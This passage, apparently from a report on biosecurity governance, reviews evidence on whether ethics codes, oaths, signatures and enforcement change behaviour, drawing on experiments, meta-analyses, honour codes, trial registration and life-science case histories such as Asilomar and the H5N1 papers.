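None of those 19 students would write the cheating software. The published counts imply that 12 of the other 44 (27 per cent) would, a statistically significant difference. McNamara and colleagues suggest that linking people's decisions to notorious cases may influence those decisions more than a code does.

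This idea is promising, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence on the code, because researchers did not randomly assign which students remembered the Volkswagen scandal. Students who follow such news may already care more about pollution or corporate fraud. A student who had just agreed to write the software might also be reluctant to add that it reminded him of a scandal.

The professionals' answers are more worrying, because 42 of the 105 said they would write the software, including 43 per cent of those who had seen the code and 38 per cent of those who had not. Only one of them mentioned Volkswagen. Before a biosecurity course replaces its code with case histories, it would be worth giving a random selection of participants a short account of a relevant scandal to see whether it changes their answers.

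### Colleagues and punishment

Earlier experiments on business students gave conflicting results. In a laboratory experiment, Hegarty and Sims (1979) found fewer unethical decisions when there was a code. Cleek and Leonard (1998), in *Can corporate codes of ethics influence behavior?*, gave 150 business students a questionnaire with seven scenarios and concluded that corporate codes were not influential. The ACM experiment partly repeated Cleek and Leonard's study with software developers.

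McNamara and colleagues cite six studies from other fields that found fewer unethical decisions where a code existed, and two, including Cleek and Leonard's, that found no significant effect. Small studies often miss real effects, and journals have tended to prefer positive results, so a six-to-two majority could appear whether codes have a modest effect or none.

A code may also work only under certain conditions. Koetz and Hudson (2025), in *The Influence of Formal and Informal Ethical Systems on Employees' Unethical Decisions*, asked 374 American managers about Alex, a new manager who is choosing a supplier and receives an expensive phone from one of the candidates. The researchers randomly varied three things: whether the company's code clearly said to return gifts, whether breaking the rules could lead to dismissal or only to a warning and training, and whether Alex's colleagues kept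 their gifts. Participants rated how likely Alex was to keep the phone, from 1 (extremely unlikely) to 7 (extremely likely). The average ratings were as follows.

| Code and punishment | Colleagues return gifts | Colleagues keep gifts |
|---|---|---|
| Vague code, weak punishment | 2.22 | 5.18 |
| Vague code, strong punishment | 1.75 | 5.59 |
| Clear code, weak punishment | 1.83 | 5.00 |
| Clear code, strong punishment | 1.93 | 4.27 |

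Colleagues' behaviour had by far the largest effect, moving the average rating by about three points. The code and the punishment made almost no difference when colleagues returned gifts. When colleagues kept them, a clear code with weak punishment scored 5.00, hardly better than the 5.18 for a vague code, but adding strong punishment to the clear code reduced the rating to 4.27.

This fits Canada's argument that a code without sanctions is easy to ignore. It also suggests that sanctions have a limited effect, because 4.27 is still on the "likely" side of the scale. There is also some support for Lichtenberg's point that people comply more readily when they expect others to, though here people were reacting to what colleagues did rather than to what a code led them to expect.

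Koetz and Hudson also conclude that strong punishment backfires when the code is vague, because employees take it as a sign that the rules are for show. This conclusion is shaky because the two averages being compared, 5.18 and 5.59, come from groups of fewer than 50 people on average, and a difference of 0.4 between groups that small could easily be chance.

These results describe what people expect a fictional manager, Alex, to do. The researchers asked about Alex because people tend to give flattering answers about themselves. In a preliminary study that asked about both, when the colleagues in the scenario kept gifts, participants often said that Alex would do the same but that they would not. This is a reason to be cautious about the ACM study, whose participants predicted only their own behaviour.

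### A reminder of the Ten Commandments

Some experiments give people a chance to cheat instead of relying on predictions. The psychologists Mazar, Amir and Ariely published the best known in 2008. They gave 229 people a sheet of number grids and asked them to find two numbers in each grid that added up to 10. Two randomly chosen participants would receive $10 for every grid they reported solving. Half the participants tore out the sheet and kept it, so nobody could check what they reported.

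Before the puzzles, some people wrote down as many of the Ten Commandments as they could remember, and others listed ten books they had read at school. Among those who could cheat, the book group reported solving an average of 4.22 puzzles and the Commandments group 2.77. People who had to hand in their sheets solved about 3.1, whichever list they had written. The moral reminder seemed to have eliminated cheating.

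The experiment is based on the theory that people cheat a little when they can still think of themselves as honest, and that a reminder of moral standards makes it harder to do both. If the theory is right, a code could reduce cheating just by being displayed. The finding became widely known, and researchers cited it in policy recommendations to President Obama.

For *Registered Replication Report on Mazar, Amir, and Ariely (2008)*, Verschuere, Meijer and colleagues (2018) had 25 laboratories repeat the experiment with a total of 5,786 students. The original researchers supplied their materials and approved the procedure, and each laboratory committed to a plan in advance. In the main analysis of 19 laboratories and 4,674 students, students who could cheat reported solving an average of 0.11 more puzzles after recalling the Ten Commandments than after listing books, with a 95 per cent confidence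 interval from 0.09 fewer to 0.31 more.

This null result is much more informative than the ACM one because it makes a reduction of even a tenth of a puzzle unlikely, whereas the original reduction was 1.45 puzzles. Recalling a religious text may differ in its effects from reading a professional code, and students solving puzzles have no professional reputation to protect. Still, this experiment no longer gives good reason to expect a code to improve behaviour merely by bringing morality to mind.

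### Signing at the top of the form

Many institutions ask staff to sign a code, so it would be useful to know whether signing affects behaviour. People usually sign a declaration of honesty at the end of a form, after they have filled it in. *Signing at the Beginning Makes Ethics Salient and Decreases Dishonest Self-reports* (Shu, Mazar and colleagues, 2012) appeared to show that an easy change, moving the signature to the beginning, made people more honest.

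The paper reported two small laboratory experiments, with 101 and 60 participants, and a field study of 13,488 car insurance customers. The customers reported their odometer readings, and lower mileage generally means cheaper insurance. Collins recounts in *A default of disbelief* that those who signed first appeared to have driven 2,427.8 miles more per car, a difference of about 10 per cent. Governments tried to apply the idea to their own forms.

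Max Bazerman, one of the five original authors, later tried to build on the result with Ariella Kristal and Ashley Whillans. *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* (Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, 2020) reported six new experiments with 5,794 participants in total. The other four original authors joined for the last experiment, a direct repeat of the original study's first laboratory experiment with 1,235 people, more than ten times the original number. None of the six experiments found that signing first made people more honest.

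Kristal and colleagues also noticed that, in the insurance data, the two groups' cars had very different mileages before the study began. The odometers averaged 75,034 miles for customers who would sign at the end and 59,693 for the others. Random assignment of more than 13,000 people should almost never produce a gap of 15,000 miles. In August 2021, the research-integrity blog Data Colada published evidence that somebody had fabricated the data. The journal retracted the 2012 paper on 13 September 2021, as co-author Mazar (2023) notes.

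The affair removes the evidence for moving a signature to the top of a form, but it doesn't settle whether signing is better than not signing. Kristal and colleagues said they had not tested "honor codes, oaths, or honesty statements" in general. Two of the laboratory experiments, one old and one new, included people who signed nothing, and neither showed a difference between them and people who signed at the end. The groups were small, so this is only weak evidence against signatures.

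### Honesty oaths

Taking an oath involves more than signing, because people promise something about what they are about to do. In the largest test, *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content* (2024), Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues recruited 21,506 people in Britain and the United States for an online game in which participants could gain real money by evading tax. Forty-four researchers had proposed and selected 21 oaths, and each participant took one of these or none.

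Ten of the oaths significantly increased tax compliance, by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points. The other eleven had no statistically clear effect. The study averaged nearly a thousand people per version, so it could detect effects that the ACM experiment would almost certainly have missed. Even if the ACM code had worked as well as the best oath, McNamara and colleagues would probably have found no effect.

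The wording of the oaths evidently mattered. Zickfeld and colleagues found limited evidence that an oath's effect depended on anything other than its content. According to Prague University of Economics and Business' *Management summary Research Study*, neither experts nor laypeople could reliably predict which oaths would work best, although the experts did somewhat better.

The diplomats and academies in earlier sections argued for years about the wording of codes, with no way to tell which version would influence anyone. Testing several drafts online with a few thousand people would cost little compared with an international conference. The results might not hold in laboratories, but a draft that had no effect on people's choices even a minute after they read it would be a poor candidate.

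Most smaller studies find that oaths have some effect. *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty* combined several experiments and found a "small but not trivial" effect, with an odds ratio of about 0.79. At that ratio, if half of a group would cheat without an oath, about 44 per cent would cheat under one. In one of the experiments, however, the oath increased dishonesty. The combined effect was also considerably smaller than in earlier pooled reviews, and previous studies outside the laboratory had often found no effect.

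*Can We Commit Future Managers to Honesty?* reports a game in which one player sends another a message that may be false. Offering future managers a truth-telling oath reduced dishonest messages from 56 to 41 per cent. The evidence for that overall fall is weak (p = 0.070, one-sided), but the oath had a much stronger effect on lies that hurt the other player than on lies that benefited both. This might be encouraging for codes about misuse, which are also meant to prevent harm to others, though in the game the harm was certain and fell on an identifiable partner.

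### The Dutch bankers' oath

After the 2008 financial crisis, the Dutch government required senior bankers to take an oath from January 2013, and extended the requirement to everyone who worked at a bank from January 2015. Loonen and Rutgers (2016), in *Swearing to be a Good Banker*, put the number of employees covered at 250,000. Those taking the oath promise, among other things, to put the customer's interests at the centre and to act openly. A code of conduct and disciplinary rules accompany the oath, so the code is enforceable.

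No study had shown that the bankers' oath would work. Loonen and Rutgers quote the finance minister, Jeroen Dijsselbloem, as saying "we don't know" whether it would have the intended effect. Their survey in March 2014, before the oath became compulsory for most staff, found that people knew little about it and did not much trust it, and that bank employees were particularly opposed. DutchNews' *Bankers must uphold oath of integrity, says finance minister* (2016) reported that the same pair had interviewed 800 bankers and found that two-thirds of the financial staff who swore the oath did not feel bound by it.

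People who feel bound by a code do not necessarily behave well. Weitzel and Kirchler (2022), in *The Banker's Oath And Financial Advice*, observed how advisers behaved. They sent 51 trained actors to 201 branches of two large Dutch banks. Each actor played a customer who wanted an €8,000 car and was considering a loan, but had €12,000 in savings and no plans for the money. An independent Dutch institute recommended keeping about €3,800 in reserve, so the customer could just afford the car without a loan, although a loan was better for the bank.

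Some actors said nothing more. Others first said they had heard about the bankers' oath and asked what it was for. A third group did not mention the oath, but said their own bank seemed to care more about profits than clients, and asked how the bank they were visiting protected its customers' interests.

When the actor said nothing more, 46.3 per cent of advisers recommended the loan more strongly than the savings, compared with 29.9 per cent when the actor mentioned the oath. The question about customers' interests had no clear effect on this measure, so the oath itself seems to have mattered, not just the hint that the customer was wary.

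This is the best evidence in this section that a professional promise can influence real work, but the true effect could easily be much smaller than 16 points. If the researchers divided the visits equally, the percentages represent 31 of 67 advisers and 20 of 67, and on a simple comparison, chance would produce a gap that large about one time in 20. Much of the improvement also consisted of neutral advice, although a clear recommendation to use the savings would have been better for the customer.

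More importantly, every adviser had already taken the oath, as the law required, so the experiment had no group without one and tested only the effect of a customer's reminder. That reminder may have made advisers remember a solemn promise, or realise that the customer knew of a disciplinary body to complain to. The second explanation would make the result evidence for enforcement more than for oaths.

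Weitzel and Kirchler also asked 122 Dutch experts in financial regulation and policy to predict the results. The experts were too pessimistic about the advisers, expecting 63.1 per cent to favour the loan without a reminder, and too optimistic about the reminders. They expected the indirect question to work as well. In an earlier study at a Dutch bank, Harms (2018) used a similar scenario to test an ethics training programme and found no effect on the advice staff gave. That result gives reason to doubt the assumption, made by many in the debates about biosecurity codes, that education will succeed where a text alone fails.

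A funder could fairly easily adapt the bankers' experiment to biology. It could mention the relevant code on a random half of its application forms, just before asking about possible misuse, and compare how many applicants in each group identified a risk or proposed a safeguard. Independent reviewers who did not know which form each applicant had received would need to judge the answers, because writing more about risk does not necessarily make an experiment safer.

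### Short tasks and long decisions

Nearly all these experiments measure a choice that people make within minutes of reading, signing or swearing something, and the stakes are small. Participants in the signing experiments could gain anywhere from ten cents per answer to about $50 in total, and those in the vignette studies could gain nothing. An oath that stops someone from stealing a few dollars may not persuade a virologist to give up a three-year project on which a student's thesis and a grant renewal depend.

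The cheating experiments also test deliberate dishonesty, such as reporting six solved puzzles after solving three. In dual-use research, by contrast, the difficulty is often that a scientist has not noticed a risk, or honestly disagrees with a colleague about its size. The ACM vignettes come closer to this kind of judgement, but participants' answers had no real consequences.

The experiments may exaggerate a code's lasting effect, because people probably pay most attention to a text just after reading it. They may also miss some of its effect, because a participant alone at a computer cannot use a code to support a refusal, discuss it with colleagues or fear that a funder will enforce it. Koetz and Hudson's results suggest that colleagues and penalties matter a good deal, and a short experiment can only describe them to participants.

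The bankers' study differs from the others in timing, since most of the advisers could have taken the oath several years before the visit. Without a reminder, almost half of them still favoured the loan. There is no way to know how many would have favoured it if they had never sworn, but a customer's question at the start of the meeting appears to have added to any effect the oath already had.

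## Comparisons of companies, universities and journals

*The Effectiveness of Business Codes* (Kaptein and Schwartz, 2008) reports that 52.5 per cent of the world's 200 largest companies had a code of conduct in the early 2000s. Some American colleges have had honour codes for students for more than a century. Researchers can therefore compare organisations that have codes with those that do not, and study conduct over years rather than minutes. The main weakness of these comparisons is that the companies and colleges chose whether to have a code.

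### Seventy-nine studies of business codes

Kaptein and Schwartz found 79 empirical studies of whether companies' codes work, and sorted them by result.

| Result | Share of studies |
|---|---|
| Codes are effective | 35% |
| Codes have a weak positive effect | 16% |
| Codes have no significant effect | 33% |
| Mixed results | 14% |
| Codes do harm | One study |

If codes had no effect and the studies were unbiased, we would expect about two of the 79 to find a statistically significant benefit by chance, and about two to find significant harm. Instead, 28 found a benefit and one found harm. Chance alone can't explain that, but a bias shared by most of the studies could.

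The tally is also less precise than it looks. Mathews's 1987 study of legal action against American manufacturers appears in three of the five groups. A survey of accountants by Rich and colleagues is among the 28 positive results, although Kaptein and Schwartz write elsewhere in the review that the accountants saw no improvement in behaviour. Every study counts equally, whether it collected 17 questionnaires or 10,000.

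The results vary mainly because the studies measured different things. In 61 per cent of them, researchers asked people, usually by questionnaire, what they thought happened in practice. This method tends to favour codes, especially when people rate their own company's code. In one survey, 91 per cent of managers said they were satisfied with theirs. In another, 41 per cent of executives thought codes reduce unethical conduct. Only four of the 79 studies used fairly objective data, such as the number of civil actions against a company.

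Definitions also varied. Some researchers counted a statement of values as a code, while others meant a set of specific rules. Depending on the study, success meant less fraud, less child labour, a better reputation or a more diverse workforce. One study tested whether codes affected attitudes to diversity without checking whether any of the codes mentioned it. A biosecurity researcher could easily make the same mistake by counting every university with a research-integrity code, even if the code never mentions misuse.

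Kaptein and Schwartz knew of no study that related a code's effect to how the company had written it. Kaptein and Johan Wempe had used the slogan "coding is everything" in 1998, but ten years later nobody had tested the claim.

### The size of the average difference

*The Deterrent Effects of Ethics Codes for Corporate Crime* (Schell-Busey, 2009) is a meta-analysis of 36 studies published before 2004. It combines their results statistically to estimate how large an effect is, rather than counting how many studies found one. To estimate the effect of having a code, Schell-Busey used only studies that compared people or companies with and without one. She treated enforcement separately.

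Most of her results are standardised differences, written $d$. This is the gap between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. A $d$ of 0.2 is conventionally considered small. If scores follow a bell curve, it means the average person in the group with a code behaves better than about 58 per cent of the group without one, compared with 50 per cent if there were no effect.

| Comparison | Outcome | Effect ($d$) | 95% confidence interval | Results combined |
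|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code or no code | Individuals' judgements | 0.19 | 0.00 to 0.37 | 11 |
| Code or no code | Individuals' intentions | 0.28 | 0.01 to 0.55 | 5 |
| Code or no code | Individuals' behaviour | 0.20 | 0.09 to 0.31 | 8 |
| Code or no code | Companies' behaviour | 0.17 | 0.04 to 0.31 | 10 |
| Enforcement or none | Individuals' judgements | 0.18 | −0.07 to 0.42 | 4 |
| Enforcement or none | Individuals' intentions | 0.38 | 0.00 to 0.76 | 3 |

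Having a code is associated with slightly better conduct. The estimates for enforcement are not statistically significant, but they come from very few studies and are about as large as those for having a code, or larger, so they are only weak evidence that enforcement doesn't help. In two further studies, employees rated how far they agreed that their company enforced its code. Their agreement had a small but statistically significant correlation with better company behaviour ($r$ = 0.14).

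The quality of the underlying data limits what the averages can show. Of the studies, 86.5 per cent relied on people's own reports for the outcome, and 73 per cent did not randomly assign the code. Schell-Busey compared the randomised studies with the rest. The randomised studies found a much larger effect on judgements (0.49, against 0.08 in the others) but a smaller one on behaviour (0.12, against 0.23). Neither the 0.12 nor its difference from 0.23 was statistically significant. One interpretation is that reading a code changes what people call wrong more than it changes what they do, but with only three randomised results for each outcome, this is little more than a guess.

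Unpublished studies are another concern, because Schell-Busey's search found none that she could include. She calculated that eight missing studies that found no effect would reduce the estimate for individual behaviour from 0.20 to 0.10. She considered this reassuring, but it seems less so given how easily a company or a doctoral student could abandon a survey that found nothing.

### Companies that choose to have a code

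The difference between companies with and without codes may be entirely a selection effect. An example with invented numbers shows that even a little selection could produce this difference.

Suppose there are 100 careful companies and 100 careless ones. Each year 5 per cent of the careful companies and 15 per cent of the careless ones break the law, and a code makes no difference to either group. Now suppose that 65 of the careful companies adopt a code, but only 35 of the careless ones do. The expected numbers of lawbreakers are

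$$\text{with a code: } 65 \times 0.05 + 35 \times 0.15 = 8.5 \text{ in } 100$$

$$\text{without a code: } 35 \times 0.05 + 65 \times 0.15 = 11.5 \text{ in } 100.$$

A researcher who could not tell careful companies from careless ones would conclude that codes prevent about a quarter of lawbreaking. Meta-analysts often convert percentages like these into a standardised difference with the formula

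$$d = \frac{\sqrt{3}}{\pi}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{0.115/0.885}{0.085/0.915}\right) \approx 0.19.$$

That is slightly more than the 0.17 Schell-Busey found for company behaviour, so fairly mild selection could produce her entire estimate even if codes had no effect.

Selection can also make codes look worse than they are. Mathews examined civil actions that four federal agencies brought against American manufacturers between 1973 and 1980, and found that codes had a slight but statistically insignificant effect. Kaptein and Schwartz point out that a company facing legal action has an extra reason to write a code, and that a company with a code may be an easier target for regulators, either of which would hide a real benefit.

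A survey of 2,390 people at American organisations with at least 200 employees, which Kaptein published in 2011, found that unethical behaviour was more common where companies promoted their codes more often. U4's *The effectiveness of integrity led anti-corruption interventions* (2022), a literature review from an anti-corruption research centre, reports Kaptein's explanation that companies may remind staff of the code after a scandal, in which case the misconduct caused the reminders.

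Following the same organisation over time can help. Kaptein and Wempe found that damage to company vehicles at Amsterdam's Schiphol Airport fell by 25 per cent within six months of the airport introducing a code. This outcome measure is unusually good because it came from the airport's damage records rather than opinions of the code. But there was no comparison airport, and damage varies with traffic and weather. If the airport introduced the code because damage was unusually high, damage would probably have fallen anyway. Six months is also a short follow-up, and Kaptein and Schwartz cite a warning that companies find it hard to keep a code important once the first enthusiasm fades.

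### Having a code and enforcing it

Kish-Gephart, Harrison and Treviño (2010) combined more than 30 years of research on unethical choices at work, covering individual character, the situation and the organisation. They found no detectable effect from merely having a code, but people made fewer unethical choices where organisations enforced one. Schell-Busey, by contrast, found a small positive effect from having a code. An effect of about 0.2 can easily appear in one collection of studies and not in another, so the two results conflict less than their conclusions suggest.

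Other comparisons also favour codes backed by measures such as training. The only study in Kaptein and Schwartz's review that found harm was a 1994 survey by the Ethics Resource Center, an American research organisation. Employees viewed ethical behaviour at work less favourably where their company had only a code, and more favourably where it also had ethics training and an ethics office. Unsupported codes may make staff cynical, or they may be common in companies whose managers care little about ethics.

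A study of Polish civil servants is more relevant to the question of penalties. According to U4, Meyer-Sahling and Mikkelsen (2020) asked officials about kickbacks in their workplace and about the use there of codes of ethics and of disciplinary codes that set out penalties. Codes of ethics on their own had no statistically significant association with kickbacks. Where agencies also used disciplinary codes, officials who reported more use of codes of ethics tended to perceive fewer kickbacks. Meyer-Sahling and Mikkelsen concluded that "appeals and threats appear to support each other". This fits Canada's warning about codes without sanctions.

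Integrity pacts for public contracts are another example. A government body and the companies bidding for its contract all promise not to pay or take bribes, and an independent monitor, usually a civil society group, watches the process. Evaluations for Transparency International, the anti-corruption organisation that developed the pacts, found them moderately effective. The evaluators thought the pacts' effectiveness depended less on the promise than on how well monitors could spot irregularities and press the authorities to punish them.

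Together these studies provide decent evidence that organisations that enforce their codes tend to behave better than those that have a code but do nothing to enforce it. It is also unlikely that writing a code and doing nothing else usually produces a large improvement, because the studies should have found one more consistently. They cannot show how much conduct would improve if a particular organisation began to punish breaches.

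The same employee often reports both a company's enforcement of its code and the misconduct there. Someone who likes the company may answer favourably on both, which produces a correlation even if enforcement has no effect. Managers who enforce a code may also hire more carefully, set more realistic targets or behave better themselves. Schell-Busey found that support from senior managers correlated more strongly with companies' behaviour than enforcement did (0.23 against 0.14), and the two are hard to separate in a survey.

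Most of these surveys also questioned people only once, which limits what they can show about cause and effect. *Rotten apples, bad barrels and sticky situations* (Barends, Capezio and colleagues, 2019), a review of research on misconduct at work for CIPD, the British professional body for human resources staff, lists three conditions for a causal claim: the two things must vary together, the cause must come first, and researchers must rule out other plausible causes. A one-off survey meets only the first condition. Combining a hundred such surveys gives a more precise estimate of the correlation but does not meet the other two conditions, so Barends and colleagues give reviews of them the lowest grade they accept as evidence.

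A large company could get better evidence at little extra cost. It could introduce penalties at half of its sites, chosen at random, and at the other half a year later, then compare recorded breaches between the two groups during that year. It would need inspections that did not depend on staff reports, because penalties might change how willing people are to report colleagues.

More recent reviews mostly show the same pattern. Babri and colleagues reviewed 100 studies of corporate codes in 2021. Most found a positive relationship between codes and ethical intentions or behaviour, and the reviewers concluded that codes control unethical behaviour "to a limited extent". They also observed that standardised codes seem to work less well across national borders, which gives some support to China's and Australia's preference for locally adapted codes. U4 rates the evidence on codes as "limited/contested"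 and recommends linking codes to regulation and enforcement.

Some recent research looks beyond whether a code exists. Kaptein (2009), in *From Symbolic to Substantive Documents*, proposed five other factors that determine a code's effect, including its content. The Institute of Business Ethics (IBE), a British charity, rated the public codes of the 350 largest companies on the London Stock Exchange in 2023. *Quality matters* reports that 189 of these companies had a public code and that 108 of those codes met IBE's standard for a good code, fewer than a third of all the companies. IBE's 2025 research examined whether the presence or quality of a code was linked to employees' satisfaction and perceptions of their workplace. However, satisfied employees can still break the rules, and any link could arise because profitable, well-run companies can afford both a good code and good working conditions.

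### Student honour codes

Honour codes are a useful comparison because students at many colleges face the same temptation to cheat in exams and essays. Under a traditional American honour code, students promise not to cheat and often sit exams without a supervisor. The promise is part of a system in which other students usually help to judge those accused of cheating, and the penalties can include suspension or expulsion.

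The best-known evidence comes from *Academic dishonesty* (1993), for which Donald McCabe and Linda Treviño surveyed students at 31 American colleges, some with honour codes and some without. According to U4, they found about 50 per cent less cheating in exams at colleges with codes. That difference is much larger than the business studies found on average. A follow-up in 2002 again found less dishonesty at colleges with codes, and surveys had pointed in the same direction since the 1960s.

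Students' answers may exaggerate the difference in cheating between colleges with and without honor codes. A student who has promised not to cheat, at a college that takes pride in its code, may be more ashamed to admit cheating, even in an anonymous survey. Applicants can also choose a college partly for its code, and traditional codes have been most common at small private colleges where students know each other and their teachers. Some of these colleges might have had less cheating than others even without a code.

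McCabe and Treviño found that the behaviour of other students had by far the strongest association with cheating. Students who thought their classmates cheated were much more likely to say they cheated too. Cheating probably does spread from student to student to some extent, but cheats may also choose friends who cheat, or tell themselves that everyone does it, and a survey cannot easily separate these explanations.

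A code may still work through peers, as Lichtenberg argued. McCabe and Treviño argued that honour codes help students understand and accept what the college expects, and give them a higher opinion of their classmates' honesty. U4 reports some consensus in later research that the benefit comes from discussions between students and staff about what the code requires and the consequences of breaking it, rather than from the code itself.

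This offers some support for involving scientists in writing and discussing their codes, but the conditions are less favourable in biology. Students take exams every term and can see the people sitting next to them, while a biologist may face a serious dual-use decision once in a career and not know what other laboratories did in the same position.

### Journals that refused unregistered trials

Medical journals provide a clearer case of a norm backed by a gatekeeper. Clinical researchers used to be able to leave disappointing trials unpublished, or change the main outcome after seeing the data, so doctors saw a flattering selection of results. If researchers have to describe each trial in a public register before it starts, others can see which trials were never published and which had their main outcome changed.

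The United States opened such a register, ClinicalTrials.gov, in 2000. A 1997 law already required researchers to register certain trials of treatments for serious or life-threatening diseases, but many did not comply. In September 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose members included the editors of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, *The Lancet* and *JAMA*, announced that their journals would stop publishing unregistered trials. Trials starting from July 2005 had to register before enrolling patients, and those already under way had until 13 September 2005.

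Zarin, Tse and Ide (2005), who worked on the register, counted 13,153 trials in it in May 2005 and 22,714 in October, a 73 per cent increase. By April 2007 it contained more than 40,000, and researchers were adding over 200 a week.

This comparison also lacks a control group, and the journals were not the only source of pressure. In 2004 New York's attorney general sued the drug company GlaxoSmithKline for concealing unfavourable trials of an antidepressant, and the company agreed to publish its results. Even so, the evidence of cause and effect is much stronger here than in the business surveys. The register recorded what researchers did, so the evidence does not depend on their own accounts. The increase was very large and coincided with the editors' deadline. Researchers had known the arguments for registration for years, so it is unlikely that those arguments persuaded thousands of them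 in the same few months.

The journals did not apply their rule perfectly. Mathieu and colleagues (2009) examined 323 trials in three medical specialties that leading journals had published in 2008. Only 45.5 per cent were adequately registered, meaning registered before the trial ended with the main outcome clearly stated. Another 27.6 per cent were not registered at all. Even among the adequately registered trials, 31 per cent had discrepancies between the registered and published outcomes. An editor can check for a registration number in seconds, but comparing the register with the paper takes longer, and many editors evidently did not do it.

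Compliance with the related duty to report results has been worse. For many clinical trials, a 2007 American law requires whoever is responsible to post a summary of the results on ClinicalTrials.gov, generally within a year of completion, or risk fines of more than $10,000 a day. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) checked 4,209 trials whose results were due and found that 40.9 per cent had reported on time and 63.8 per cent had reported at all. The government had not fined anyone, and DeVito and colleagues thought that the lack of enforcement probably explained the poor compliance.

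The law threatened a much heavier penalty than the editors did, but researchers who failed to post results could reasonably expect nothing to happen. Those who hoped to publish in a leading journal had good reason to expect trouble over an unregistered trial. Enforcement may not explain the whole gap in compliance, because registering a trial also takes much less work than preparing its results.

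The editors' power also depended on researchers wanting to publish in their journals. They could not influence a company that was happy to leave a failed trial unpublished, which is partly why it took a law to get results reported. A journal could similarly require biologists who wanted to publish there to submit an assessment of possible misuse, but by then they would have finished the experiment. A funder could require the assessment before the work began.

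## Case histories from the life sciences

American biologists have worked under a funder's safety rules since 1976, when the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of medical research, turned an agreement among scientists into conditions for its grants. That case and five later ones show how particular norms took hold or failed. For each, it helps to ask what the norm was, who knew about it, what happened, and what made people change their behaviour.

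Case histories cannot show how often codes work, because historians and journalists have nothing to report when a virologist reads a code and quietly drops an experiment.

### The recombinant DNA moratorium

In April 1974 a committee of leading molecular biologists, chaired by Paul Berg, met to discuss the new technique of recombinant DNA. The encyclopedia article *Asilomar Conference* lists their three recommendations: a temporary moratorium on the most dangerous experiments, an NIH committee to draft guidelines, and a conference. All three came about. According to Time's *Doomsday*, the moratorium covered experiments with animal tumour viruses and experiments that would make bacteria more toxic or more drug-resistant.

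The committee's letter appeared in *Science* in July 1974. Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the moratorium as "universally observed". Nobody inspected laboratories to confirm this, but a scientist who broke the moratorium could hardly have published the results without revealing the violation.

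No other voluntary norm in these cases has such a good record, but the conditions were unusually favourable. The letter named particular kinds of experiment, so scientists could tell whether it applied to them. The field was small and its members read the same journals. The people asking for restraint were also giving up their own experiments, and everyone knew a conference would soon reconsider the matter. A laboratory lost little by waiting a few months as long as its rivals waited too, and Lichtenberg expects a shared norm to work best in that situation.

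Participants at the Asilomar conference in February 1975 concluded, though not unanimously, that recombinant DNA research should resume under strict guidelines. NIH issued guidelines in 1976, which NIH (2026) still calls "a term and condition of award". The federal government provided most of the money for this research in the 1970s, so the condition applied to nearly every American university laboratory in the field. It did not bind private companies, although many said they would follow the guidelines.

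Scientists had more reason to break the rules once the research resumed, because they were competing again. In 1977 a team in San Francisco that was trying to clone the insulin gene used a DNA carrier before NIH had certified it, and later repeated the work with an approved one. In 1980 Martin Cline, a doctor in Los Angeles, gave recombinant DNA to two patients abroad without his university's approval, and NIH cut some of his grants. The moratorium shows that scientists can restrain themselves for several months without penalties, but it provides much less evidence about whether they would have followed the guidelines for decades if their funding had not depended on it.

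### The Soviet weapons programme

The Soviet Union helped to negotiate the BWC, joined it in 1975, and secretly expanded its biological weapons programme. Chas (2022) calls this a major breach of "both the letter and spirit" of the treaty. Much of the work took place under Biopreparat, an ostensibly civilian organisation. The Federation of American Scientists quotes one estimate of at least 47 laboratories and test sites with more than 40,000 workers, 9,000 of them scientists.

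The leaders who broke the treaty knew about it. A paper from the National Defense University in Washington traces the decision to start the new programme to the Politburo and the military's General Staff. The scientists knew less, and Biopreparat's staff picked up some of what is now known about the programme's planning from talkative military colleagues. Some of the staff also had reason to think the work was defensive. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* reports Leitenberg and Zilinskas's finding that in the late 1960s the United States ran a deception campaign falsely implying it had a secret biological weapons programme. The campaign may have strengthened an existing Soviet belief that the Americans had never really stopped.

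A code of conduct could probably have done little here. If it had required scientists to report violations to the authorities, they would have been reporting to the people who had ordered the violations. The state was their employer, funder and censor, so no independent body could block the work. A professional society could not have protected a member who resigned in protest.

A programme that employs 9,000 scientists must consist mostly of ordinary ones. They had salaries, colleagues and perhaps a sincere belief that they were protecting their country. The earlier argument that codes are for people of ordinary morals, and that weapons scientists are not such people, therefore also looks too simple. A code might have influenced some of these scientists in a freer country, but in the Soviet Union the few who wanted to tell outsiders had to defect.

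In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain and revealed that the Soviet programme was ten times larger than British or American intelligence had estimated. Ken Alibek followed him to the West in 1992. By then the Soviet Union had collapsed, and Biopreparat later lost more than half of its scientific staff. Exposure, diplomatic pressure and a shortage of money curtailed the programme, which the treaty alone had failed to do. Zilinskas points out that the scientists' accounts cover only the programme's ostensibly civilian side, and that the Ministry of Defence ran the larger part in strict secrecy.

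### The bird-flu papers

In September 2011 the virologist Ron Fouchier, of the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, announced that his team had modified the H5N1 bird-flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, the best animal stand-in for humans in flu research. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team in Wisconsin had done similar work. The Dutch biosecurity code was then four years old, and the screening it called for might have given early warning.

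Both teams had already finished their experiments and submitted their papers when the alarm came from abroad. CIDRAP's *Dutch export rules could block publication of Fouchier H5N1 study* recounts that in December an American advisory board recommended that the journals leave out key details, in case someone used them to make a dangerous virus. As an earlier section mentioned, one of the Dutch researchers had never imagined that the board would object.

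The code made so little difference because it relied on funders and publishers to ask about misuse, and neither of the main gatekeepers was Dutch. NIH had paid for the experiments, and the journal was *Science*. That left Fouchier's institution and the scientists themselves, who saw the work as a contribution to public health. Their view was reasonable, since knowing which changes let bird flu spread between mammals might help people watch for them in nature. The scientists could weigh risks against benefits, as the code required, without learning that American security advisers would weigh them differently.

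In January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in this kind of experiment, which they later extended to about a year. The pause was voluntary and covered a small field whose leaders had signed it, like the 1974 moratorium, but unlike that moratorium it came after the most controversial experiments and after governments had begun to threaten action of their own. When it ended in January 2013, researchers with American funding still had to wait for the government to settle its conditions for paying for such work.

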